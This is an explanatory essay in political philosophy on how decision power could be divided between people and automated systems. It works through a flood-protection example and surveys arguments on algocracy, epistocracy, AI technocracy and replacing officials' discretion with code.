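# Dividing Political Decision Power Between People and Automated Systems

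## What it means to divide decision power between people and machines

How to divide decision power between people and automated systems is a question in political theory and public administration. Decision power is the ability to settle what a community does, at any stage from choosing which problems to address to judging the results. An automated system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person settling each case. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data, while others follow rules that people wrote. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes the use of such software in criminal justice, tax auditing, social services, immigration and defence. Theorists disagree about how much further governments should extend its use and which parts of a decision should stay with people.

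The idea of dividing decisions between people and machines is older than current AI. In 1962 the Soviet engineer Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network for controlling the economy, and between 1971 and 1973 Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked on Project Cybersyn, a system to help manage the national economy. Newer proposals extend to political choices, including what a community should aim for and who makes the final decision.

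### One decision in seven steps

An imaginary town has 10 million euros to spend on flood protection and must choose between two projects that would each cost the full amount. A wall along the river would protect the old centre, which has 300 homes and most of the shops, and would prevent an average of 900,000 euros of damage a year. Pumps and a basin in the low-lying eastern district would protect 1,200 homes and prevent an average of 600,000 euros of damage a year. The decision has seven steps, from first raising the problem of floods to dealing with complaints about the result, and an automated system could have a part in any of them.

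| Decision step | In the town | What an automated system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Floods get the money ahead of the school roof, and some projects make the shortlist | Draw up the shortlist from damage records and river sensors |
| Setting the objective | The town settles what counts as success, such as the least damage in euros or the most homes kept dry | Infer an objective from residents' past choices |
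| Gathering views | Residents, shopkeepers and engineers say what they want and what they know | Summarise comments, or predict the views of people who sent none |
| Deciding | Someone picks the wall or the basin | Rank the projects, with binding effect |
| Carrying out | Contractors build, and afterwards someone runs the gates and pumps | Open and close the gates in a storm |
| Reviewing | Someone checks the results and hears complaints | Compare forecasts with real floods |
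| Revoking the arrangement | The town changes who decides, or withdraws the software | Make withdrawal hard, if nobody on the staff can do the work without it |

"The machine decides" can therefore mean different things. Suppose the councillors choose minimizing damage in euros as the objective and promise to build whatever the software ranks first. The wall prevents 9 cents of damage a year for each euro spent and the basin 6 cents, so the software ranks the wall first. No person picked the wall, but the councillors' choice of objective largely determined the result. If they had asked for the most homes protected, the same software with the same data would have ranked the basin first, because it protects 120 homes per million euros and the wall protects 30.

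In another arrangement, the councillors keep the vote and the software only sets the agenda. It builds the shortlist from damage records, which give more weight to expensive buildings, so it removes the basin before the council meets. A local newspaper would correctly report that elected people voted for the wall, but they had no other option to vote for.

Even a system that only carries out decisions can make the one that matters to the people affected. In a storm, it might close a gate within minutes, without asking anybody, and flood one farmer's fields to save a street. At the other extreme, software might hold every step except revoking its own authority, which would stay with people. Whether a town could use that power would then depend a good deal on whether it still had anyone who knew how to run the pumps.

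### A scale of machine agency

Researchers on digital government have tried to put arrangements like these in order. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, describe a spectrum and name the points on it by preposition. From the least machine agency to the most, it runs:

- Government *through* algorithms. The software is a tool that carries out defined tasks under direct supervision, as when a tax system applies fixed rules to standard forms.
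- Government *with* algorithms. People and software work as partners, each doing what it does best. A planning platform models the effects of a policy, and human planners take the results into their deliberations.
- Government *by* algorithms. A significant share of the decision-making shifts to the system, as in predictive policing platforms that determine where patrols go. People often supervise and no longer produce the solutions themselves.

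Engin and colleagues add government *of* algorithms, meaning the rules that govern the relationship itself. Their examples include Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires impact assessments, and the European Union's AI Act.

The scale is useful, but its upper end is unclear. Engin and colleagues describe government *by* algorithms as one in which systems turn from tools into "active partners" and people review recommendations, which sounds much like the partnership one point lower. They also define algorithmic government as keeping human oversight, so a system that nobody oversees has no clear place on the scale. A single label for a whole system also hides differences between its steps. The town's software could be a tool while the council compares projects and a decision-maker once the gates start to close.

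### Algocracy, or rule by code

Code can also govern people without making any decision that an observer could point to. The word for this, algocracy, or "the rule of algorithm", comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh's research on work. In 1999 and 2000 Aneesh studied Indian companies that did software work for American corporations, and held about 50 formal interviews and a similar number of informal ones with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the two countries. American companies were then cutting layers of middle management. Aneesh argued in *Technologically Coded Authority* that control had moved into the software, while some scholars saw the cuts as the end of bureaucratic control.

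The argument rests on a comparison of how different systems get people to do things. A bureaucracy needs people who accept the authority of impersonal rules. Surveillance works on people who know that someone may be watching. Code shapes the surroundings so that there is only one way to do the job. Aneesh's example is a bank teller filling in a form on a screen. The teller cannot put the address where the phone number goes, so nobody has to give an order to do it properly or punish a mistake. In a later article, *Global Labor* (2009), Aneesh added the market to the comparison: bureaucracy organises work by legal rules, the market by price, and algocracy by programming.

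The same thing happens in the flood town if the consultation website's menu has only two entries, wall and basin. A resident who wants the money spent on moving houses off the flood plain has nowhere to say so. Aneesh was writing about offices and described the article as mainly theoretical, so it does not show how far code governs citizens. Still, a worker who dislikes the template can look for another job, while a resident who dislikes the town's software would have to move away, so the stakes are probably higher in government. The philosopher John Danaher later brought the word "algocracy" into political theory, where it means a system of governing in which algorithms structure or make the decisions. Including "structure" in the definition preserves Aneesh's point.

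### Power, authority and legitimacy

On Lazar's account, the two-entry menu is an exercise of power. Lazar separates "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise would not. One party can exercise power over another by affecting their interests directly, changing their options, or shaping their beliefs and desires. Lazar measures this power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people one party has power over). If the electorate is evenly split, a tiny influence on each voter can amount to large power over the electorate.

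Software may hold power itself, or it may always be somebody's instrument. Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A floodgate that closes whenever the water reaches three metres fails this test, and the power belongs to whoever chose three metres. A system that learned its own rule for closing gates, and acts too fast for anyone to intervene, may pass. Lazar already counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as fairly clear cases of software that holds power, and says that holding power in this sense does not require consciousness or moral agency. One could doubt whether software "could do otherwise" in any sense that matters. But readers who reject the idea of machine power still have to identify the person in effective control, which is hard for some systems.

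Authority differs from power because it is a right. A robber has power over a shopkeeper but no authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a speed limit, which drivers have a duty to obey once a political authority sets it. Most theorists add that the duty comes from the source of the order and does not depend on its merits. If the council has authority and votes for the wall, residents of the eastern district owe their taxes for it even if they think, perhaps rightly, that the basin was better.

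This is practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. The encyclopedia distinguishes it from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. If software forecasts floods better than any engineer, a town has reason to believe its forecasts, but it takes a further argument to show that the town should obey it.

Legitimacy, finally, is the property that makes it permissible for a ruler or a procedure to impose decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some philosophers think it can exist without authority, so that a state may rightly issue commands that its citizens have no duty to obey. Sociologists often use the word to describe what people believe. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, considered a regime legitimate if its members believed in it, out of tradition, faith in a leader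 or trust in legality. Such belief helps explain why people comply, but it can be mistaken. Even if nine in ten residents trust the flood software, it may still be wrong to impose it on the tenth.

Aneesh argues that authority built into code needs no legitimacy in Weber's sense, because people who see no alternative have nothing to compare it with. Such authority may well not depend on people believing it is rightful, since the bank teller complies with the form whatever the teller thinks of it. But this leaves open whether the people who designed the form had any right to do so, and the absence of alternatives makes that question more pressing.

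### Justifying a procedure by its results, or by how it treats people

Philosophers have two main ways of arguing that a political procedure may bind people. One looks at what the procedure achieves. Its best-known version is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis". Roughly, it holds that someone has authority over people if they would comply better with reasons that already apply to them, such as keeping their families safe, by following that person's directives than by working things out for themselves. The directive then replaces some of their own reasons rather than adding to them. A resident who leaves when the flood office orders an evacuation will usually do better than one who watches the river and decides for herself, so the office has authority over residents in this matter.

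Raz wrote about people and agencies, but his test depends on how well the subjects comply with their own reasons, so a defender of machine rule can try to meet it with software that has a good enough record. Evacuation is the easy case, because nearly everyone agrees on what a good outcome would be. When the town has to choose between shops and homes, it is much less clear what complying better with one's reasons would mean.

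Critics say that good results are not enough. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour against the residents' will and then governs them well. Most readers feel that something is still wrong, and Simmons concludes that what is missing is consent. Defenders of results answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority notes, that real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence, which may explain the feeling. A cleaner test would be a town whose budget is handed to excellent software without the residents' consent, since one can stipulate that the software harms nobody.

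The other kind of argument judges a procedure by how it treats the people it binds. John Locke held that nobody may be subjected to political power without their consent. David Hume replied that staying in one's country doesn't show consent when leaving is so hard, just as a man carried aboard a ship while unable to resist doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Requiring consent also gives a veto to people who refuse for bad reasons, such as wanting the flood wall without paying for it. John Rawls required only that power follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Theorists who follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau hold that a decision binds people only if they could take part in making it. For an automated system, Locke's view requires that people agreed to it, Rawls's that it operates within terms they could accept, and the Rousseauian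 view that they had an equal part in what it produced.

Lazar argues that power over others must serve good ends and also meet standards for how it is used and who uses it, because even power with good ends raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps for contact tracing worked well only with a protocol from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing by health authorities. Lazar leaves aside whether they struck the right balance, and objects that the companies made a choice that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states. Someone who judged power only by its results would have no objection if the balance was right.

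### The positions and where they part

Six positions draw on these ideas. The most radical would give power to whichever system judges best, extending the older idea of epistocracy, rule by those who know more, to machines. A narrower proposal keeps human lawmakers but uses code to replace officials' discretion, their freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules permit. Others would keep democracy but infer the public will from behavioural data or from digital twins, models that each predict how one citizen would vote. Object-mediated democracy would let things and devices convey part of the public will alongside speech and votes. More cautious theorists want people to decide, with machines informing them and mediating between them. Some argue on principle that public decisions must come from people who can answer for them. The six positions differ on three questions: whether machines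 judge political questions better than people do, whether automation removes human power or moves it to other humans, and whether people who hand over power can take it back.

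## The case for rule by the most competent system

"Algorithmic aristocracy" is a fair description of the most radical of the six positions, if aristocracy has its old meaning of rule by the best, though no school of thought goes by that name. The strongest argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some judges pick out the better decisions more reliably than others do.
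3. Automated systems are, or will become, the most reliable judges.
4. Whoever judges most reliably should decide.
5. So automated systems should decide.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Building the flood town's wall on a hilltop would be worse than either of its two projects, and an engineer is more likely than a random passer-by to see why. Premise 3 is a factual claim, and several theorists grant it to see what would follow. Premise 4 raises most of the philosophical problems, and it is easy to overlook because the step from "it knows best" to "it should decide" feels natural.

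The philosopher David Estlund finds the same structure in older arguments for rule by the wise. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists the three parts Estlund identifies as a truth tenet (some political questions have correct answers), a knowledge tenet (some citizens know more of the answers) and an authority tenet (greater knowledge justifies political authority). Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third.

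### Who the rulers would be

Rule by the most competent system can mean rule by the systems themselves or by the people who build and own them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how owners could come to rule. Companies might direct their AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for profit, and authoritarian governments might use agents to stifle dissent. People would control the agents in both cases. In *Democracy's Discontent*, Calloni (2026) uses the new word "sophocracy" for an order in which the means of cognition are in private hands. Calloni focuses on the investor Peter Thiel and places sophocracy in a line of elite rule that runs from aristocracy to technocracy.

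The numbered argument supports rule by systems, not by the people who control them. If a company's flood model is the best judge in the country, premise 3 is true of the model, but it doesn't cover the judgement of the company's directors, who might adjust the model to favour a district where they own land. A defender of algorithmic aristocracy has to explain how the model's judgement would prevail over theirs. One answer is to put the model beyond anyone's control, but then nobody could correct it either.

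### Rule by the wise, from Plato to Brennan

Plato argued in the *Republic* that political authority belongs with those most capable of using it wisely and justly. Aristotle saw a gap in this argument, which Estlund explains in *Why Not Epistocracy?* with the example of a college entrance test. The top scorer would do worse alone than in a team with the next few best scorers, even though adding them lowers the average ability. Similarly, a wise ruler will usually decide better with others.

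Aristotle allowed an exception for a person so much wiser than the others that consulting them would gain nothing. He thought such a person ought to rule, and that the others' claim to authority over them would be ridiculous. Hardly any human could meet that condition, but a defender of machine rule can say that a superintelligent system would. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites an opposing view from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups of people who think differently outperform individual experts, however capable. If she is right, Aristotle's exception may never apply.

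John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal was milder than Plato's. Everyone would have at least one vote, and the better educated would have more. Mill did not want the largest class to be able to control politics without giving reasons to anyone else, and he wanted institutions to recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund considers this the most formidable version of rule by the wise, partly because education is much easier to identify than wisdom. In a town of 1,000 voters with 300 graduates, giving each graduate a second vote would raise the graduates' share of the votes from 30% to 46%.

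In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised competently and by competent people, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He proposes a "moderate epistocracy" that restricts the vote to people with enough political competence. Critics charge that this turns experts into bosses. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan replies that his argument treats incompetence as a reason to deny people power and does not need the claim that expertise entitles anyone to it.

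That answer is hard to apply to machines. If competence means meeting a fixed standard, many people meet it, and a machine with a higher score has no better claim to power than they do. If it means being the best judge available, no person qualifies once a better machine exists. But then superior knowledge justifies holding power, which is the claim Brennan set out to avoid.

### Sætra's magical decision box

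The most developed argument for giving the power to machines is more limited than its title suggests. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, starts from three premises:

- A society's fundamental moral values are the standard for judging policies, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
- Governments should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
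- AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

The provisional conclusion is that AI should have the power to find and enact those policies. Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, and calls the paper "null and void" until some system can. The defence is shallow because the premises alone are not enough to decide the question. Sætra tests them against five political objections and largely leaves aside bias, privacy and freedom.

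To keep technical questions out of the way, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People feed it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it far outperforms human experts at reaching the goals people give it. Nobody has found a major error, and nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks a society could well use such a box, and replies to the objections as follows:

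- *People need politics in order to flourish.* Few people take much part in politics now, and a politics about basic values might be easier to join than one about tax schedules.
- *A government in which people do not participate will seem illegitimate to them.* They would participate, as equals, in settling the values. They could also help design the software, as people did in WeBuildAI, a project that made a food donation service more efficient and, in participants' eyes, fairer.
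- *Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing.* Taken literally, this rules out even brake assistance in cars. What matters is that some person answers for the result.
- *Nobody can follow the system's reasoning.* Politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge the system by its results.
- *Nobody is clearly accountable.* The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the system.

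The reply that a system can be judged by its results works better for some policies than for others. Residents can see within weeks whether new traffic lights shorten journeys, but a basin built for the worst flood in a century may not be tested for decades. Until then, they can rely only on the system's prediction that it will work. Sætra also argues that AI is transparent so long as nobody hides anything, but by that definition a system that no human can understand would count as transparent.

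Sætra's conclusion applies only if people keep control of society's values and goals through a democratic process, and if the system has supervision and a backup for when it fails. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many machine-learning models had problems because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. Sætra also accepts that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, and that many of them aim for profit. Some groups may therefore have reason to object to a real system that they would not have to a box that nobody made.

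Sætra's division of labour depends on separating goals from means. If the flood town's residents set a goal as precise as "the least damage in euros", they have nearly made the decision themselves. If they agree only on something like "protect homes and livelihoods fairly", the system has to decide how many homes a shop is worth, which is a question of values. The division is most convincing where goals are precise and means are complicated, as with pumps and traffic lights.

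### Arandjelović's case against democracy

The computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović has a much lower opinion of democracy than Sætra does, but he denies that anyone can separate values from political decisions in this way. In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (2021), he argues that democracies quickly become oligarchies in which a powerful few control the opinions of the many. He adds that good political decisions require knowledge of history, economics, statistics and many other subjects that most voters lack, and that nobody proposes a popular vote on which drugs doctors may prescribe. He also argues that a smaller political role need not imply lower worth, since children cannot vote and nobody thinks they matter less.

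Arandjelović therefore wants AI to help replace democracy, peacefully and with broad support. The replacement would be a mixed constitution run by people, in which democratic votes settle some matters, bodies of the most competent people decide others, and randomly chosen bodies possibly decide the rest. AI would mainly help to change minds, for example through a game in which players try out differently constituted parliaments alongside simulated politicians. Arandjelović says that societies should firmly reject letting AI make legislative decisions itself, at least while it is not sentient. Value judgements enter every stage of political decisions, and Arandjelović argues that nobody can formalise them even in principle, partly because people's beliefs are inconsistent.

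Arandjelović accepts rule by the best humans but rejects rule by machines. The case against machines seems weaker than Arandjelović suggests, because inconsistent values are a problem for human legislators too, who have to weigh shops against homes without a formula. The case against voters is also incomplete, because evidence that they are ignorant does not show that an unelected body would govern better. Arandjelović leaves the design of the mixed constitution for later, apart from a safeguard that would let citizens suspend the normal government by forcing a referendum, much as Swiss citizens can force a national vote.

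### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund's best-known objection to rule by experts is that expertise does not confer authority, even when the expert is right. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The objection applies to a computer as much as to a doctor, because both inferences go from knowledge to authority.

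In an online debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan applied the question to majorities, which also boss people. He wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. Democracy then needs a justification other than the majority's size.

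Since most people never consented to their state, Estlund asks for a justification for its rule that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule, do not qualify, but some mistaken views do. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, and their doubt would defeat a claim to rule them on that basis.

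Trial by jury can pass this test without being especially accurate. A verdict has moral force even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a prisoner whom he privately believes innocent. Accuracy still matters, because a verdict would lack that force if the court tossed a coin, but another procedure might be more accurate than a jury. Estlund argues that democratic laws generally bind people in the same way, because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept.

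An automated system might come closer to passing than the pope would. Every resident of the flood town can compare the software's forecasts with the height of the river, and after enough years it may become unreasonable to doubt the forecasts. But scoring the software on its choice between the wall and the basin requires a standard for a good choice, and the old centre and the eastern district disagree about that standard. A good record therefore supports premise 3 mainly where people already share a standard.

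Estlund only conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could meet the acceptability test, which requires every qualified point of view to accept that the arrangement serves justice better than democracy. This leaves an opening for machine rule. Estlund also holds that people can come under an authority without consenting to it, if refusing would have been wrong. A machine that met the acceptability test might be such an authority, and much of Estlund's reasoning would then favour it over democracy.

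Critics doubt the test itself. Caplan suspects that it comes close to a circular defense of democracy. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail it, but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund overlooks some plausible forms of epistocracy and does not rule out all of them. Estlund also offers no general account of which objections qualify, and whether rule by machines passes the test depends almost entirely on that. Two people who agree about a system's record could still disagree about whether distrusting it is reasonable.

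### Hidden biases

Landa and Pevnick (2019) separate the dispute over who counts as wiser from a "demographic objection", which applies even if everyone agrees on who the wise are. Suppose most graduates in the flood town live in the old centre. With double votes, they might choose the wall in good faith because they know what a flooded shop costs but have never seen a flooded flat in the eastern district. This shared gap in their experience could cancel the benefit of their education.

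Mill's defender can repair this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the town by race, class, sex and neighbourhood. Estlund replies that some biases are "latent", meaning nobody can realistically test for them. For instance, the sample might still contain unusually many racists. Other biases are "conjectural", meaning something nobody has thought of might tend to accompany education and distort judgement. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund says only that such doubts would not be unreasonable given the history, not that there is strong reason for them, but the acceptability test requires no more than this.

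Some objections to rule by experts concern the experts' financial interests and social class, and a machine has neither. Sætra groups these objections under the heading that technocrats are people too, and thinks they apply less readily to computers. Donahue, in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI.

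That seems only partly right for hidden bias. A system without interests can still reproduce the biases of its data and its makers, and a resident who suspects this is as reasonable as one who suspects the graduates. Testing could reveal some latent biases, since engineers could run the same software on thousands of invented towns and see whether rich districts keep winning, which nobody can do with graduates. Conjectural biases would remain, because testers look only for biases they have thought of.

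Another objection is that a single ruling system is a group of one, so any leaning it has will affect every decision it makes. Estlund notes that a privileged group's interests do no harm if the group is a random sample of the population and is not too small, because its members' interests then reflect everyone's.

### Lechterman's perfect politician

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman asks what would remain of the case for democracy if a machine had every advantage as a ruler. He imagines an "algocrat", an autonomous system that has analysed everything available in digital form, from Confucius to patents and restaurant menus. It can use the scholarship on bias to correct for slanted sources. It considers what citizens want but does not have to follow their wishes, and it rules by its own judgements about justice and the common good.

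Some philosophers defend democracy by its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that they would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to the algocrat if it did better on all of these and engineers had solved problems such as hacking and unreliable judgement.

Other philosophers defend democracy as part of social equality, because unequal political power marks some people as inferior to others. Lechterman doubts that this defence would hold either, because the algocrat would not live among the people it ruled or enjoy privileges at their expense, and all of them would be equally without power. But this assumes that nobody controls the algocrat. If a company could retrain it or switch it off, the company's directors would have power over everyone else, and the egalitarian objection would fully apply again.

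Lechterman draws another defence of democracy from recent work on self-determination. People who have a voice in making their laws can see their social world as their own work. Under an algocrat, they might feel alienated from that world even if the algocrat governed in their interests. Lechterman is unsure how much self-determination matters, since many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice.

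Donahue's alternative, the "Collective Moral Achievement Objection", is that any form of epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. The town does something admirable if the old centre's residents vote to protect the poorer eastern district at their own expense, but it achieves nothing if software makes the same choice, even though the district stays just as dry. Keeping that opportunity means the town may also vote selfishly, which would harm the eastern district.

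*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on people authorising it conditionally, as equals, and that once they regard a system as superintelligent, it is hard to see who would be qualified to resist its judgement. This difficulty is easy to miss under Lechterman's stipulations. Estlund's test requires people whose objections count, but if everyone treats disagreement with the system as proof that the objector is mistaken, there are no such people and the system passes by default.

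### Who would hold each step in the flood town

Sætra's technocracy and Lechterman's algocrat are both forms of machine rule, but they would leave the town's residents with very different amounts of power.

| Decision step | Sætra's technocracy | Lechterman's algocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Mostly the system, within the residents' goals | The system |
| Setting the objective | Residents or their representatives | The system |
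| Gathering views | Residents debate values, and may help design the software | The system decides which preferences count |
| Deciding | The system | The system |
| Carrying out | The system, with people able to step in | The system |
| Reviewing | A human council | Lechterman does not say |
| Revoking the arrangement | People, who keep a backup | Lechterman does not say |

In Sætra's version, residents who chose protecting the most homes as their goal would get the basin, and they could dismiss the system if it performed badly. The algocrat might reject both objectives and move houses off the flood plain, regardless of what the residents thought. Arandjelović would leave all seven steps to people, many of them unelected, and would let residents force a referendum. Where owners control the system, they control every step assigned to it in the table, and they also control revocation unless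 the town can run its pumps without them.

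## The case for replacing officials' discretion with code

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, give the main philosophical argument for a narrower proposal, in which people make the laws and software only applies them. Their term "rule by automation" covers any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. A simple example is a camera that tickets drivers for running a red light, and a much more ambitious one is software that decides who gets bail. Their argument hardly depends on whether machines decide better than people. Even an official who always decides well, they argue, has a kind of power over citizens that a free and equal society has reason to reduce.

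### How an official can dominate a citizen

The idea of freedom behind this argument comes from neo-republicanism, a school of political philosophy associated above all with Philip Pettit. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with what the slave does. If freedom means being left alone, it is hard to explain what is wrong with this arrangement. Neo-republicans answer that the master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave's choices depend on the master's mood. They call this domination. It requires an agent who can intentionally interfere with someone's choices and whose use of that power nobody controls. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom from domination if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

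Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so an official can have some of this power without resembling a slave master. Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials may do, but someone still has to apply the laws and decide what the vague ones mean. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police searches that require "reasonable suspicion". Even if every citizen had an equal say in adopting that standard, courts would often defer to the officer's opinion of what looks suspicious.

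Pettit thinks that discretion of this kind is acceptable under four conditions:

- People can contest the decision, and officials face punishment for abuse.
- Trust in the official is reasonable by local standards.
- Citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official.
- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

Sparks and Jayaram reject the view that someone who loses out under these conditions has simply had "tough luck". They argue that a person whom the police search is still subject to another person's will, even if the officer means well. They add that the conditions, especially trust in the police, are hard to meet in practice. The comparison with the kind master is imperfect, because no court would have heard the slave's complaint. But a court that later declares a search unlawful still cannot undo it.

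Pettit might also reply that discretion is unavoidable because, without officials to enforce the law, citizens could dominate one another, which would be worse. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes between the state's job of protecting citizens from one another and the question of how the state itself should treat them. Sparks and Jayaram answer that software can now do much of the protecting without an official's discretion. A machine has no will of its own, it applies the same rule to everyone, and nobody has to flatter it. If they are right, the state can no longer justify officials' power as necessary, at least where software can do the job.

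### Rule over none

The argument from equality draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects several familiar defences of democracy, including the idea that it gives people what they want. His own defence starts from the concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. Kolodny (2023) uses the same concern to explain the value of the rule of law and what is wrong with corruption and paternalism.

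Equality is a reason to prefer elections to hereditary monarchy, but *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) concludes that it also counts against representative democracy, because elected officials rule largely as they see fit between elections.

Kolodny distinguishes procedures that give everyone an equal say, such as a vote, from "merely equal" ones that may give nobody any say, such as a lottery for military service. Sparks and Jayaram see an advantage in the lottery, because no interest group can capture it. They also note that Kolodny writes favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past". The dead cannot be anyone's social superiors, because the living have no ongoing relations with them. The dead cannot enforce their laws, but software could, and Sparks and Jayaram argue that it is no more a social superior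 than the dead are.

They also use Gowder's account of the rule of law, which has three conditions. Officials may use force only when a good-faith reading of existing rules permits it, the rules and their application must be public, and neither the rules nor their application may draw irrelevant distinctions between people. Software cannot act in bad faith, and its designers can restrict the factors it considers. That restriction is easier to guarantee for a fixed rule than for a system that learns from data, which may find a substitute for a forbidden factor. Publicity is even harder to guarantee, since *The Rule of Law and Equality* requires officials to explain their decisions on reasonable demand and to give people a chance to argue about how the rules apply to them.

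*Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that unequal political power is at most contingently related to social inequality. A tax inspector who can waive a fine may not be anyone's social superior outside the office. If this is right, the argument from equality is weaker, but the argument from domination still applies because the taxpayer depends on the inspector's will.

### Courts and parliaments made of code

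Legislators have more discretion than any police officer, so the case for automation may apply to them too. Tagiew (2020), in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, would automate both courts and legislatures. His courts would rely on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. A vending machine works similarly, releasing a drink after payment without a judge or a shopkeeper. Tagiew proposes writing criminal laws, taxes and the state's own obligations as smart contracts. Many smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter, but Tagiew thinks any trustworthy way of running them would do.

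The automated legislature would use mechanism design, a branch of game theory that starts from the behaviour one wants and looks for rules that would produce it. Software would search through many possible laws and predict the effects of each:

1. It looks for a reliable record of what a similar law did.
2. If there is none, it analyses data on how people behave under similar rules, or data from economic experiments.
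3. If no useful data exist, researchers run a new experiment.
4. If the analysis still gives no clear prediction, the software simulates the law with artificial agents that imitate human behaviour.

Tagiew applies this to renting in Germany. A landlord can start legal action once a tenant is two months behind with the rent, but Tagiew says an eviction takes more than a year. Large landlords can absorb the loss, but small ones avoid tenants with poor credit, which makes it harder for young workers to move for work. An automated legislature could adjust the rules as the economy changes, and might make insurance against unpaid rent compulsory.

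A simulation might predict fairly well how many tenants would lose their homes under a faster procedure, but it could not determine how many evictions are acceptable in exchange for more flats on the market. Tagiew's design takes such preferences as given, whether they come from a dictator, an elite or the people, and he admits that engineers might become the new elite. He leaves out full automation of the executive because he thinks dealing with a crisis like COVID-19 would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

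*Governance of Things* (Wagener, 2022) describes a state without representatives, run as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO is built from many smart contracts. Its members vote on rules in advance, and the software carries them out. In a "state DAO", citizens would vote on general guidelines, AI would work out the detailed decisions, and smart contracts would execute them. Existing DAOs usually weight votes by how much capital each member holds or has contributed, so a democratic state would need a different voting rule.

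Many supporters are libertarians who regard the state as a business and its citizens as customers who should be free to leave. They also hope that automatic execution will make corruption impossible. Narrower projects have also aimed to prevent corruption, including the Ukrainian justice ministry's 2017 trial of blockchain auctions and Albania's virtual minister for public procurement.

Wagener, a critic of the state DAO, argues that a conventional program is legitimate because it follows rules that people agreed on beforehand, whereas a learning system keeps readjusting itself and may stop following them. Its goals also have to be quantities, and a numerically optimal budget may still not serve the common good. The point about learning is also a problem for Sparks and Jayaram, because much of what they like about automation comes from fixed rules that people can plan around, which a state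 DAO would lack.

### Is bureaucracy already an algorithm?

In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, the sociologist James Hughes (2018) argues that people exaggerate how new automated government is. He calls bureaucracies "in effect algorithms", so automating them just removes the bureaucrats and the paper. He considers even "an eye for an eye" an algorithm for justice. Hughes thinks the important question is who controls the rules, and that town hall meetings, journalists and demonstrations are too slow to oversee an automated state.

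Citizens therefore need automation of their own. Hughes wants them to practise "sousveillance", or watching the powerful from below, and to use software for debating and organising. Eventually, he also wants them to enhance their minds with devices connected to their brains. His more ordinary examples include the Ushahidi app that Kenyans used to report election fraud and violence, a Helsinki project that notified residents of council decisions that concerned them, and a chatbot that successfully contested 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York.

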